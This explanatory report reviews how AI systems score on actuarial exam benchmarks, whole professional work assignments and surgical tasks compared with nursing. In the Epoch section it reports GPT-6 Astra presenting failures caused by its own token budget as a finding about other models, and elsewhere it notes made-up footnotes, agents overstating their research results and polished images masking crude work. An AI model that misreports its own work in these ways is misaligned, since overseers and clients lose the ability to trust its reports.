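One of the five had a PhD in actuarial science, three had master's degrees and one was an undergraduate. Each spent about 20 hours on a sample of 300 questions, with Excel, R and textbooks but no internet.

Five people are too few to represent a profession, and GPT-5.5's nine-point lead on knowledge depends heavily on who was in the group, since the best of the five scored 92%. The people's lead on the other two parts is more convincing, because even the weakest of them beat every model. But the models answered all the questions and the people answered only a sample, so some of the gap could be due to the sample being easier than the full set.

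The models might have seen old exam questions in training. Chen and colleagues checked this with knowledge questions from the May 2026 exams, which are probably too recent to have been in the training data. GPT-5.5 got 94.5% of those right and 93.2% of the older ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain its score.

### Questions that arrive already framed

One knowledge question asks for the value of a pension-like income of 100 a year for a 45-year-old who has an extra risk of dying in the first year. The question states the mortality table, the extra risk and the interest rate. The answer is 1,700, about 80 less than for someone without the extra risk. In practice, an actuary would have to find out about the extra risk and decide how large it was.

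One practical task is to decide whether two examiners' average marks differ, given the marks each awarded for the same ten answers. A test that compares the examiners answer by answer gives a p-value of 0.019, which is low enough by the usual 5% standard to conclude that the averages differ. A test that treats the two sets of marks as unrelated gives about 0.25, which is too high. Choosing between these tests is a modelling decision, but the question reveals which one to use, because it includes an instruction to take into account that both examiners marked the same paper.

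The case studies are closer to an actuary's job because the relevant figures are scattered through a long file. But the question specifies what to find out, and the benchmark leaves out contact with clients, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also turned open questions into lists of statements to accept or reject, so the model doesn't have to generate the relevant points itself.

### Why the models lost marks

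A case-study answer scores zero unless it includes every correct option and no others. In one example, the solver judges eight statements about an airline's debts, six of them true. One false statement gives the airline's equity over three years as 199, 89 and 22, but the true statements imply that the middle figure should be about 76. A solver who missed this error would score zero.

Chen and colleagues also rescored the models with half marks for incomplete answers. GPT-5.5's score rose from 56.3% to 64.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 55.5% to 69.5%. Both are still well below the 79.6% that people scored without half marks, so strict marking doesn't fully explain the gap.

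Chen and colleagues conclude from this rescoring that models mostly overlook relevant evidence rather than misread it. That conclusion fits Gemini better than GPT-5.5. Assuming that only answers with no wrong options earned half marks, GPT-5.5's 8-point rise means that 16% of its answers were incomplete but otherwise correct. It failed 43.7% of the questions, so most of its failures included at least one wrong option.

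Chen and colleagues sorted the errors on the practical tasks into three types. In the first, which was rare, the model never produced working code or an output. In the second, its code had problems with the data, the worksheet or a function. In the third, the code worked but used the wrong actuarial model, formula or derivation. They conclude that the main weakness is actuarial knowledge, but this may be slightly overstated, because they describe the second type as a mixture of actuarial and tool-use problems.

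The models were also at a disadvantage because they had to write their code in one attempt, without running it, while the people could use Excel and R as they worked. The models would probably have done better with a chance to correct their code, as small models did in the optimisation tests.

### Differences between countries' exams

GPT-5.5's scores varied a lot depending on which association had set the exam:

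| Source of the question | Knowledge | Case studies | Spreadsheets and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American associations | 97.7 | 55.0 | 80.3 |
| British association | 95.2 | 43.4 | 80.0 |
| 13 other associations | 91.4 | 74.0 | 61.4 |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to local regulation, which affects what counts as a correct answer. That is a reasonable explanation for the knowledge scores, but unfamiliar local rules would also lower scores on the smaller associations' case studies, and GPT-5.5 did far better on those than on the British or North American ones. The exams may simply differ in difficulty and style. The five people's scores on each group of exams would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues report only their overall results.

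Most of GPT-5.5's shortfall on the practical tasks came from the 58% that the smaller associations supplied. It scored about 80% on the British and North American tasks, within five points of the overall human average.

### Multiple choice and open answers

In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) used AI models both to write actuarial exam questions and to answer them. One model drafted each question and its answer from the international actuarial syllabus and Wikipedia. Another wrote three wrong answers, and a model from a different company checked the work. The checker rejected about three in five drafts. Most passed after one revision, but about 15% had an unresolved objection, and Schmidt kept them in the pool with a warning label.

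Schmidt then tested 50 models on 100 difficult multiple-choice questions and 100 open-ended questions. Four models scored 98% on the multiple-choice questions. Another AI model marked the open-ended answers, and the best score was 87%.

Schmidt concludes that multiple choice overstates the ability of the strongest models, which can rule out wrong options without working out the right one. The difference may also have other causes. The open questions were all calculations, while fewer than half of the multiple-choice ones were. Some open questions may also be faulty, and when a question is unclear, a list of options can show what the writer meant. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.5 would probably have scored below 93.3% on Chen and colleagues' knowledge questions without the options.

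Actuarial calculation has also become cheap when the question is clear and complete. GPT-5 mini, one of the four models that scored 98%, answered all 100 questions for about ten US cents.

### Results for newer models

Nobody seems to have published actuarial exam results for the successors to the models tested in INS-ActBench. The closest evidence comes from related work and is mixed.

Coverage Cat's *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (2026) describes the company's own November test, in which models had to find missing facts about a fictional household, compare insurance offers, choose one the household qualified for, and apply only with permission. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 48 of these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47. In eight tasks, the cheapest offer had a condition the household didn't meet, and all three models avoided that offer every time. But AI models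 wrote the tasks from only eight sets of rules, and no independent insurance expert reviewed them. The tasks are also closer to a broker's work than an actuary's.

Results on professional spreadsheets were much worse. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that Gemini 4 Argon got the best score, 38.3%, on GDP.xlsx, a test using files such as companies' financial models. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9%. GPT-5.5 had scored 67.7% on the spreadsheet tasks in INS-ActBench, but those tasks are different, so the lower scores don't mean that newer models are worse with spreadsheets.

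Low scores can also have trivial causes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 64 of 96 attempts at Coverage Cat's tasks with the original answer form, and 95 of 96 after the company made the form more specific.

Better evidence may come in 2027. The Casualty Actuarial Society says in its *2026 Request for Proposals* (2026) that the profession has no standard way to test AI models on tasks such as sorting claims or flagging fraud. It wants researchers to build a benchmark that it can rerun on new models, and expects the final paper in June 2027. The benchmark will cover only tasks with a definite correct answer, so it probably won't measure much framing either.

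### Turning documents into data

AI has done well at some parts of data preparation. Hatzesberger and Nonneman used a small language model to sort descriptions of workplace injuries by body part and cause, then tested whether these categories helped predict the cost of claims. They trained one prediction model on facts such as age and wages, and another on the same facts plus the categories. On 600 claims not used in training, the first explained 22% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale) and the second 48%. But for claims between $1,000 and $5,000, the largest group, predictions were slightly worse with the categories.

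In their second case study, Hatzesberger and Nonneman had five AI models extract capital ratios, discount rates and financial strength ratings from the 2025 annual reports of the insurers AXA, Generali and Zurich. They repeated every extraction 20 times, compared the answers with values they had extracted by hand and gave no partial credit. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. Two smaller models got the financial strength ratings right only 67% and 72% of the time. Most of their errors came from confusing these ratings with ratings of the company's debt.

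The larger models could therefore tell similar labels apart, which is also a common difficulty in claims data. But an actuary had to know that several other ambiguities mattered, and the instructions had already settled these by specifying the currency and date of the discount rates and what kind of insurance contract to assume if the report didn't say.

In the third case study, GPT-4o classified photographs of damaged cars into six types of damage, such as dents and broken lamps. After extra training on such photographs, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% before the training and 84% for a conventional image classifier. Its lead over the conventional classifier was 13 of the 300 test photographs, which could be chance.

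The fourth is a team of AI agents that translates old actuarial programs from the programming language R into Python. The agents test the new program against the original's results and try again if it fails. This works because the old program defines what counts as correct. The correct amount for a loss reserve isn't known until the insurer has paid the claims.

Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) worked with messier documents, including medical records, claims handlers' notes and call transcripts. Their system turns these into 36 variables that actuaries could use for reserving or pricing, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The NAIC's *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a presentation for US insurance regulators, reports that the system's high-confidence answers matched experts' answers more than 95% of the time. That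 figure excludes lower-confidence answers, and the records were synthetic. Trained clinicians disagreed with one another 19% of the time, so some of these documents may not have a single correct reading.

### A competition with insurance problems

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared AI working alone with people who could use AI. In October 2025 they held a ten-day data-science competition with 17 problems from six industries. The three insurance problems were to predict how complex a claim would be, set prices according to risk, and detect fraud. The 29 teams (80 people) could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later ran several AI systems on the same problems and worked out where each would have placed.

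The competition's organizers designed it to be hard for any person or machine using a generic approach. They generated the data artificially, put useful information outside the main table in text, images or PDF files, and checked that standard methods applied to the table alone did poorly.

On each problem, teams scored from just above 0 for last place to 1 for first, or 0 if they submitted nothing. The best team averaged 0.860. The best AI system, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, averaged 0.510 and would have come 9th. Claude Code, a general coding agent, would have come 10th with 0.458. GPT-5.5 would have come 11th with 0.415, although it had only one attempt at writing a program for each problem. The lowest-ranked AI entries would have come 14th.

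Every AI system beat the median team's score of 0.156. The scoring favored the AI systems, which tried all 17 problems, because teams scored zero on any they skipped. But the three AI agents had only ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days, with up to 100 submissions for each problem. Nobody knows how the agents would have done with more time.

On the insurance problems, MorphMind averaged 0.504, which placed it near the middle of the teams that submitted solutions. Julius AI, another data-analysis tool, scored 0.786 on claim complexity and 0 on fraud. An insurer would find it hard to rely on a system this uneven without checking its work.

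The teams' reports describe what people added. Some noticed that the training data differed from the test data and told the AI how to correct for it. In the healthcare problems, people compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. Others rejected complicated AI-suggested methods that lowered their scores. Some chose a model that scored slightly worse on their own checks because they suspected that the better-scoring one had fitted chance patterns.

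These are the teams' own accounts, and people may overstate their part in a success. Some of the knowledge is also easy to find. For example, an AI agent could have looked up normal ranges for vital signs in any medical textbook.

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The best teams did beat every AI system, but the study didn't test whether teams outperform people alone, because it had no comparison group of people working without AI.

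### What actuaries report from practice

Actuaries who use AI in their own projects describe larger gains than one might expect from the benchmarks. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) summarises an experiment in which Mark Spong used an AI agent for an experience study, a comparison of the deaths an insurer expected with those that occurred. The agent explored the data, wrote and ran code, tested hypotheses, built models and drafted the report, while Spong asked questions in ordinary English and supervised. The agent's work covered much more of the job than calculation, but the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done without supervision.

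In an essay published by the Society of Actuaries (2025), another actuary reports that an AI agent often made writing actuarial functions nearly ten times faster. But the agent sometimes misinterpreted what the actuary wanted, and uncorrected mistakes spread to other functions. *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, published in The Actuary, describes an actuary who splits a coding project into small pieces instead of handing the whole project to AI. The actuary uses AI to help with each piece and keeps control of the design. This should make misunderstandings easier to catch early, but it takes more of the actuary's time.

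Detailed accounts from named insurers are rarer. For *Actuaries face an AI reckoning*, Davis (2026) interviewed Philip Natoli, chief actuary of ERGO NEXT, which insures small businesses. Early in his career, building and rebuilding reserve models in Excel was a full-time job. He recently gave an AI agent a data set and asked for a reserve study, and he says it produced one "in seconds". He was shocked that it could produce high-quality analysis so quickly. Many people on his team now open Claude, GPT or Gemini before anything else.

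This is good evidence that an AI agent can now produce a reserve study very quickly, since Natoli used to do the work himself. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the reserve, because he describes one trial and doesn't compare the result with an independent estimate or with later claims. He also supplied the data set, so the trial doesn't show whether the agent would have pointed out missing data. The agents in Ambig-DS rarely raised such gaps with the user unless invited to ask questions.

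Natoli says the new bottleneck is trust. AI can produce many more analyses, but "the actuary still has to stand in front of all of them". This seems to put the obstacle in the fifth stage, explaining and signing, rather than in framing or data preparation. But checking a reserve study also means checking its question and its data, so some framing and data preparation may have moved from the start of the work to the review.

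## How well do AI systems complete whole work assignments?

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs for famous open problems in mathematics, but in November the newest models still fell short of the standard one research organisation sets for its own staff. The best published success rate on a collection of freelance projects is 15.8%. Poor framing explains some of these failures, but probably fewer than the contrast with mathematics suggests, because most of the tests give the AI a complete brief.

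### Why mathematics is different

In November, Anthropic posted a Claude model's computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some quantities are easy to define but take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI model produced a proof for the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of the forces inside atomic nuclei, and that proof also has a Lean version.

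The computer scientist Leslie Valiant formulated the first problem in 1979, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put the second on its list of prize problems in 2000, so nobody had to find out what a client wanted. An AI system that works in Lean can also learn at once whether a step is valid, and try another if it isn't.

A little framing remains even when a proof is checked in Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether those definitions capture the intended problem. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of that proof.

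### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

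*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI systems' work met the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand over the task. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't show that AI did 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

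The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. This only partly supports the claim that machines can't frame problems, because suggesting questions is part of framing. The step they had trouble with is closer to what an actuary does when turning "how much should we set aside?" into a specific calculation.

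GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to measure the abilities of other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce while working on an answer, and made it too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, even though its own choice of budget had caused them.

GPT-6 Astra's error resembles that of an actuary who mistakes faster payments for extra claims, since both take a feature of the process for a fact about the world. But the actuary may be missing a fact that only the claims department knows, whereas GPT-6 Astra had chosen the budget itself, so better access to files or people would not have helped. Mathematical ability did not prevent the error either, since the same model set a record on mathematics benchmarks, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,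 but not on software engineering*. This is the best example in these tests of an AI system misframing a problem when it had all the facts, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

The graphic design failure was different. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. This is slightly surprising, because neural networks are supposed to be good at learning tacit knowledge from examples. But the model saw these examples in its instructions, and may have needed many more in training.

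Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can do lowers the average score. The effect is small so far, since adding the chart task back as a twelfth task with full marks would raise the average from 65% to about 68%. A bigger problem may be that Epoch's staff were grading AI systems that might replace them, which could have made them strict.

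In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had just scored a record 174 on Epoch's general index of AI capability, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Freelance projects with complete briefs

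*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The projects fall into 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, an AI agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

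At the launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects (six). The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best available model would probably do better.

Some of the increase came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer ones up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent to criticise the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The models clearly improved too. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8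 in the same general set-up, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

Outsiders can't check much of this because only 10 of the 240 projects are public. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

The index is a poor test of whether an AI system can frame a problem, because the freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the projects and knew what the client had turned out to want. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files were sufficient, followed up with the freelancers when something was missing, and left out projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. When an agent fails one of these projects, the cause is therefore usually something other than a failure to find out what the problem is.

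### Similar briefs, very different scores

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
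|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Typical output | Video, images, 3D models | Written answers | Office documents |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than needed | Only what is needed |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best AI score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The 74% means expert judges thought GPT-5.2 Pro's work was better than a professional's on 60% of the tasks and as good on another 14%. Two equally good professionals would score at least 50% against each other, so the model was slightly ahead of the professionals it was compared with.

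The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both supply a complete brief, so framing can't explain why their best scores were 70 percentage points apart. The output format probably explains much of the gap. AI models are weaker with images and video than with text, and Brand and Burnham note that standard tools such as Photoshop wouldn't run on the test's Linux computers. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also took professionals about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length seems to matter less than expected. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Current models finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, but still fail at some jobs a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

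An actuary's reports and spreadsheets are much more like the documents in GDPval than like the 3D models of earbuds in the Remote Labor Index. AI systems' low scores on that index are therefore weak evidence that actuarial work is safe from automation.

APEX-Agents may be the most relevant comparison for data preparation. Its tasks are the shortest of the three and mostly need a written answer, but the best score was only 30%. The agent has to find the right material among duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, which may well have lowered the scores. But the people who wrote the tasks also revised them to be harder for AI, and the agents had no web access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messy files.

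*GDPval* (2025) provides more direct evidence that context matters, reporting that models did better with more information about the task, more reasoning and better supporting software. The top score has changed little since February. The highest score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, though this may not be strictly comparable with the February figure. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of all work activities, more than any other benchmark it compares, so even a perfect score would leave a lot of work untested.

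Scores are far lower on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. When it came out on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4% by the end of the month. They chose fields where they expect the most powerful models to be worth paying for, and they regard the test's difficulty as its main attraction. Safety restrictions also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity. Finance and law tasks are marked all or nothing by default, as are the case studies in INS-ActBench.

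AI systems' top scores are about 80% on one test of professional work and under 20% on another, so neither number is a good estimate of how much of a profession AI can do.

### What went wrong

An earlier trial at Epoch adds some detailed failures. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work: rebuilding the website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and copying a finished article onto two websites. They failed all three. His examples and those from the other tests can be sorted into four kinds:

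| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Framing | GPT-6 Astra treated the effects of its own low token budget as a finding about other models |
| Missing context | Claude Opus 4.5 knew too little about Ho's preferences to write the article as he wanted |
| Execution | The rebuilt economic model gave the wrong predictions; ChatGPT Atlas made up footnotes; freelance agents sent an 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
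| Presentation | Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graph; freelance agents made working web games with amateurish graphics |

Some cases could go in more than one row. Opus 4.5 also left survey questions out of the article and gave explanations without evidence, which are failures of execution. Ho gave the model about 40 comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems but exposed others, and he eventually thought starting again would be easier. The comments should have helped more if missing context had been the main problem.

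Only the Remote Labor Index reports how often each kind of failure occurred. Of the work done by the agents tested at its launch, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8% was inconsistent, such as a house that changed between views. The categories overlap. The last three are failures of execution, and the first mixes execution with presentation. None of the four covers misunderstanding the client, as one would expect, since the test removed most chances to do so. These figures describe agents from 2025, and the mix of failures has probably changed since.

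Polished presentation can hide poor work. For one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the model to catch this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do such reviews, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. An insurer would face the same difficulty with a polished reserve report based on the wrong claims triangle, and these results suggest that a second AI system wouldn't reliably catch the error.

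Agents can overrate their own research too. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after using thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments. Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The goal was fixed in advance and progress towards it was measurable, so this was mostly a failure to find a good solution.

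### Is messy work a lasting barrier?

The freelance results are improving quickly. In less than a year, the success rate rose from 2.5% (6 of 240 projects) to about 16% (38 of 240), a roughly sevenfold increase in the odds of success. If the odds rose by the same factor again, the success rate would be about 58%, and after another such rise about 91%. These projections are rough, because the gain from better working conditions was partly a one-off and the remaining projects may be hard for AI in ways that the first 38 were not.

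AI systems are also getting better at using ordinary software, which should help with tasks like the one that defeated the agents in Ho's third test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Ho's own forecasts, made in February, were more cautious. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each of his three tasks by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. The October and November tests used different tasks, but no model met Epoch's standard, which is consistent with his expectation of a slow year. The chart task shows how models can start to succeed at individual tasks with little warning.

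Progress on framing is harder to judge. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) made a very loose request, asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It chose to make a video with a twist ending, which he thought was about as good as a human expert's work. So current models can sometimes do good work from a vague brief. But almost anything impressive would have satisfied Mollick, whereas an insurer that asks for a reserve estimate can get a well-made one that answers the wrong question.

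The fast improvement is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI will always produce incomplete or amateurish work. It is weaker evidence against the idea that framing problems is a barrier, because in the tests with the longest records, most of the framing was done before the agents started. Epoch's test leaves more of the framing to the agents, but it has existed only since October, and its average scores combine failures as different as misjudged experiments and cluttered graphs.

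## Is nursing harder to automate than surgery?

Surgeons train for much longer than nurses, yet surgeons have used robots in operations for decades, and nobody has built a robot that can work a nurse's shift. If this observation is right, how hard a job is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

The claim that nursing is harder to automate than surgery is about half right. Robots have done the key steps of some operations on animals with little human help, and there is no sign of anything comparable for a nurse's shift on a ward. But this compares a few surgical tasks with the whole job of nursing, and the whole job of a surgeon isn't close to automation either.

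### Where the comparison comes from

The Next Web's *Why robots make great surgeons and crappy nurses* (2021) argues that surgery is a specific skill that rewards precision, while nurses spend most of their time responding to whatever happens. A robot couldn't find a chart that a doctor had left somewhere, calm a frightened patient, or respond properly when someone who can't move misses the bedpan. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a robot to press the buttons on one kind of ventilator, but it needed new parts to work on ventilators with knobs.

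The article also says that robots can conduct "end-to-end surgeries without human aid". This was a large exaggeration, and without it the contrast with nursing is much weaker.

The usual explanation for the contrast is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers can easily match adults at some kinds of reasoning, such as playing draughts, but engineers struggle to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years. These abilities therefore feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The Medical Futurist's *Moravec's Paradox Is Against Nursing Robots* applies the idea to nursing.

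But surgery also depends on perception and movement, so the paradox should protect surgeons too. In *The Moravec paradox and its application in health care*, Armitage (2023), a British GP, expects AI to overtake doctors first at diagnosis and eventually even at sensitive conversations with patients. Until robots catch up, doctors would be left mainly with practical procedures and ethical and legal matters. This implies that surgeons would be among the last doctors to be replaced.

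Control over the surroundings explains the contrast better. Spearing and Gutacker, in *Automation of health and social care*, note that production lines standardise the size and position of every part, so a machine can repeat the same movement. They doubt that all of general surgery could be standardised this way, because patients differ in ways that are hard to plan for. Still, an operating theatre is much closer to a production line than a ward is.

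### One operation and one hour on a ward

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year. In a keyhole operation, the surgeon puts a camera and instruments through small openings, lifts the gallbladder, and clears away tissue until two tubes are visible, a bile duct and an artery. After checking that they are the right tubes, the surgeon closes each with clips and cuts it, then frees the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out.

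*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks, which are always done in the same order. The surgeon first grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, and does the same to the second. After each of these eight clips and cuts, the instrument goes back to its starting position for a new clip or a change of tool.

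In an invented example of an hour on a ward, a nurse with five patients starts giving out medicines at ten o'clock. The first patient is asleep and the second has gone for a scan. The third wants help getting to the toilet, but feels dizzy when she stands up. The nurse sits her down, measures her blood pressure lying and standing, and finds that it drops sharply when she stands. The patient's record shows that she started a new blood pressure drug yesterday. The nurse holds back the next dose, rings the doctor, and finds a colleague to help the patient to the toilet. By then the second patient is back and wants to know what the scan showed. The nurse also has to write all of this down.

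Here is how the two compare on five features that affect how easily a machine could do the work:

| Feature | Clipping and cutting | An hour on the ward | Harder to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of tasks | 17 tasks in a fixed order | Medicines, measurements, records, and whatever patients need | Nursing |
| Control over surroundings | The team arranges the patient, camera and instruments | People and equipment come and go | Nursing |
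| Definition of success | Both tubes closed and cut, with nothing else damaged | Partly open, since patients should be safe, comfortable and informed | Nursing |
| Contact with an awake patient | None | Almost constant | Nursing |
| Cost of error | Often serious and hard to undo | From trivial to fatal, sometimes with time to correct it | Surgery |

Four of the five features make nursing harder to automate. But the first column covers only the tidiest part of the operation, after the surgeon has found the right tubes. A column for the surgeon's whole week would include examining patients, deciding whether to operate, explaining the risks and dealing with complications. Most of this work involves awake patients and problems that nobody has defined yet.

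A column for the nurse's most clearly defined task would likewise make nursing look easy to automate. Even The Next Web's article says that machines can record and monitor vital signs.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots are tools that surgeons control. With the best-known, the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and steers every movement. Surgeons used it in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025.

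In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched for every surgical robot the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, found 49, and rated each on a five-level scale. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 here follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
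| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Does a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 |

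The three robots at level 3 mill bone for hip and knee implants, take samples from the prostate, and harvest hair follicles for transplants.

Other experts rate the same machines differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes the tissue itself once the surgeon has approved the plan or the settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, meaning no autonomy. But they all agree that a surgeon steers most of what people call robotic surgery.

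Autonomy may have come early to bone and eye surgery because bone keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan still fits when the robot starts cutting, and because the surgeon holds the eye still by docking it to the laser before firing. A gallbladder, by contrast, is soft and moves when anyone touches it.

### Experiments on gallbladders and live animals

The most famous experiment in autonomous surgery, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), was on this kind of soft tissue. A da Vinci robot did the clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it succeeded on all eight without anyone steering it.

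Two AI models controlled the robot, and both learned from recordings of people operating it. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first model used recent camera images to choose an instruction every three seconds. The instruction was either the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second model turned the instruction into movements. A video on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier as it moves to clip both tubes at once, then clips only one after a correction.

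Corrections matter because errors add up over a long procedure. If a robot did each of the 17 tasks correctly 99% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete the whole sequence only about 84% of the time.

But the organs were dead, so they didn't bleed or move with an animal's breathing. For the training recordings, people also cleared the tissue away until both tubes were visible, held the organ nearly upright with another robot arm, and excluded the roughly 10% of organs with abnormal anatomy, such as tubes that crossed. So people had already found and identified the tubes, which is the part of the operation most like framing a problem.

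Eight successes are also too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower.

During the test, people reloaded the clips and changed the robot's tools, which is normally a surgical nurse's job. So the experiment automated part of the surgeon's work and left the nurse's work to people. This fits the observation, but the researchers were trying to automate the surgeon, and a machine that reloads clips doesn't sound especially hard to build.

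More recently, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained an AI model on these recordings and had it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. In three, the robot grasped and lifted the appendix, brought in the second instrument and cut with an electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the model could act, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

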